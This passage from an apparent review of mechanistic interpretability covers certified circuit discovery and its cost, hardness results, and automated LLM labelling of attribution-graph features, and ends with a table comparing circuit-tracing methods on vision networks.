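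If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, one pass is enough for an even stronger guarantee that no group of components can be removed without breaking the circuit. The small network doesn't meet this condition, because adding back just one of the two offsetting edges from $q$ breaks a working circuit.

### The price of certainty

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also shows how much more computation each test takes when it must cover every input in a region rather than a sample. The method runs the circuit and the full network side by side on the same input. A verification program then calculates bounds on both outputs and tries to prove that they differ by no more than a set tolerance for any input in the region.

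On four small image networks, sampling found circuits in less than a second on average, while the certified search took between 3 and 50 minutes. In the network for handwritten digits, sampled circuits averaged 12.6 neurons and certified ones 15.8. Only 19 per cent of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. In the other three networks, the figure ranged from 9.5 to 46.5 per cent. Proving a second guarantee, which covers a whole range of replacement activations instead of just zero or the average, took up to an hour and a half. The circuits are small enough for a researcher to read, but current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.

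The same study shows that the smallest circuit in a particular network can sometimes be found despite worst-case hardness. Its method looks for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. The size of the smallest collection that meets this requirement is therefore a lower limit on the circuit's size. The researchers searched for blocking sets of up to three components, and in some runs the ordinary one-pass search had already found a circuit exactly at the limit, so no smaller one could exist. Applying this method to all of ViT-B's MLP neurons would mean testing more than eight trillion groups of three.

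Worst-case results describe the hardest networks of a given size, and trained classifiers may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They point out that ACDC is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, because it runs quickly, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit can still help predict or change what a network does, even if it contains neurons that do nothing.

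Researchers can also translate the NP-complete problems into logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often handle large formulas well. Another option is to restrict the question to a small set of neurons. Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of 20 chosen neurons takes about a million tests, however large the rest of the network is. Many of the proofs also use binary outputs, and researchers don't yet know how much easier the problems become when a circuit only has to come close to the full network's output.

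### Labelling the units

A finished graph explains little until someone knows what its units represent. Labeling ViT-B's 36,864 MLP neurons at one minute each would take 614 hours. Looking at every pair of neurons for one second each would take 20 years without a break.

Tracing reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it. A typical *DifFRACT* graph has 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges after positions are merged. Pruning still leaves about 400 nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each of about 150 graphs, at least 7,500 in total, and then grouped related features by hand.

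Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated this work for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. Annotating one such graph fully by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Their method uses another language model, GPT-5 mini, in four steps:

1. Describe each transcoder feature from five texts that activate it strongly and the words it makes more or less likely.
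2. Sort the 50 most influential features into named groups with similar meanings, called supernodes.
3. Go through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to a group or leaving it out.
4. Merge equivalent groups, drop irrelevant ones and move misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with groups that people had made when annotating 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for human groups, 81 per cent for automatic groups made from the top 50 features, and 22 per cent for random groups. In the other test, the model had to identify which five of ten texts activated the group's features. It scored 82 per cent for both human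 and automatic groups and 55 per cent for random ones.

The second result is more informative because the first test uses feature descriptions and so probably favours the automatic method, which also used them to form its groups. Both tests measure whether a group has a consistent meaning, but not whether the grouping explains the model's answer.

A further experiment tested whether the method could find the intermediate steps a model uses to answer a question. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, a model can first identify Texas and then its capital. In 97 of 100 such questions, the method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. It overlooked relevant features in two of the remaining cases, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations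 made it more likely. These questions were a favourable case because the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for.

Automatic labels also make it possible to search for interesting graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, used a language model to rate them, reviewed the top ten by hand and found two interesting enough to present. At 5 cents per graph, the annotation would cost about 50 dollars, while doing it by hand would take at least 1,000 hours.

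The method ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the edges between features. In arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the circuit. In a vision circuit, it might group two wheel features together even if one raises the car logit and the other lowers it, so their contributions would cancel.

Patel and colleagues did not test an image model. Applying their method to vision would require a model that can describe the images or patches that activate each feature, and some mid-level visual features are hard even for people to name. At such a low price, labelling may not prevent larger studies, but its accuracy for images is unknown.

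### The scale of published traces

The table lists the largest vision network each main method has been applied to, with size measured by depth because tracing gets harder with every layer. The last column matters because some methods select units without testing the edges between them. None of these methods has traced edges between single MLP neurons across all pairs of blocks in an ImageNet transformer.

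| Method | Largest vision network | Unit | Extent of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights by hand (Olah and colleagues) | InceptionV1 | Channel | Selected circuits |
| Kernel pruning (Hamblin and colleagues) | Inception | Kernel between two channels | From the input to one channel |
| Cross-Layer Attribution (Rajaram and colleagues) | InceptionV1; CLIP | Neuron | A few layers |
| Granular Concept Circuits (Kwon and colleagues) | ResNet-101; ViT-B/32 | Channel; MLP neuron | Edges between neighbouring layers or blocks |
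| NeurFlow (Cao and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | Channel | Backwards from a logit |
| Complete Path Contribution (Liu and colleagues) | Digit classifier with 12 hidden layers | Neuron | Strongest paths from input to output |
| Complete Path Contribution (Liu and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | Attention head | Two blocks at a time |
| Influential neuron paths (Wang and colleagues) | ViT-L/32 | MLP neuron | One neuron per block |
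| Vi-CD (Żukowska and colleagues) | ViT-B; OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Attention head or MLP block | All edges from input to logits |
| Residual replacement model | ViT-B/16 and two models of the same size | Sparse-autoencoder feature | Edges between neighbouring layers |
| Transcoder circuits (Ding and colleagues) | OpenCLIP and DINOv2, 86 million parameters each | Transcoder feature | All 12 MLP blocks, positive edges only |
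| Transcoder circuits (Yang and colleagues) | Gemma-3-4b-it | Transcoder feature | Language part only |
| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1[schnell] | Transcoder feature | First 16 of 57 blocks |
| Certified Circuits (Anani and colleagues) | ResNet-101; ViT-B/16 | Channel; MLP output | Certified units, not edges |
| Provable circuits (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*) | Small ResNet for CIFAR-10 | Convolutional filter | Certified agreement with the full network |
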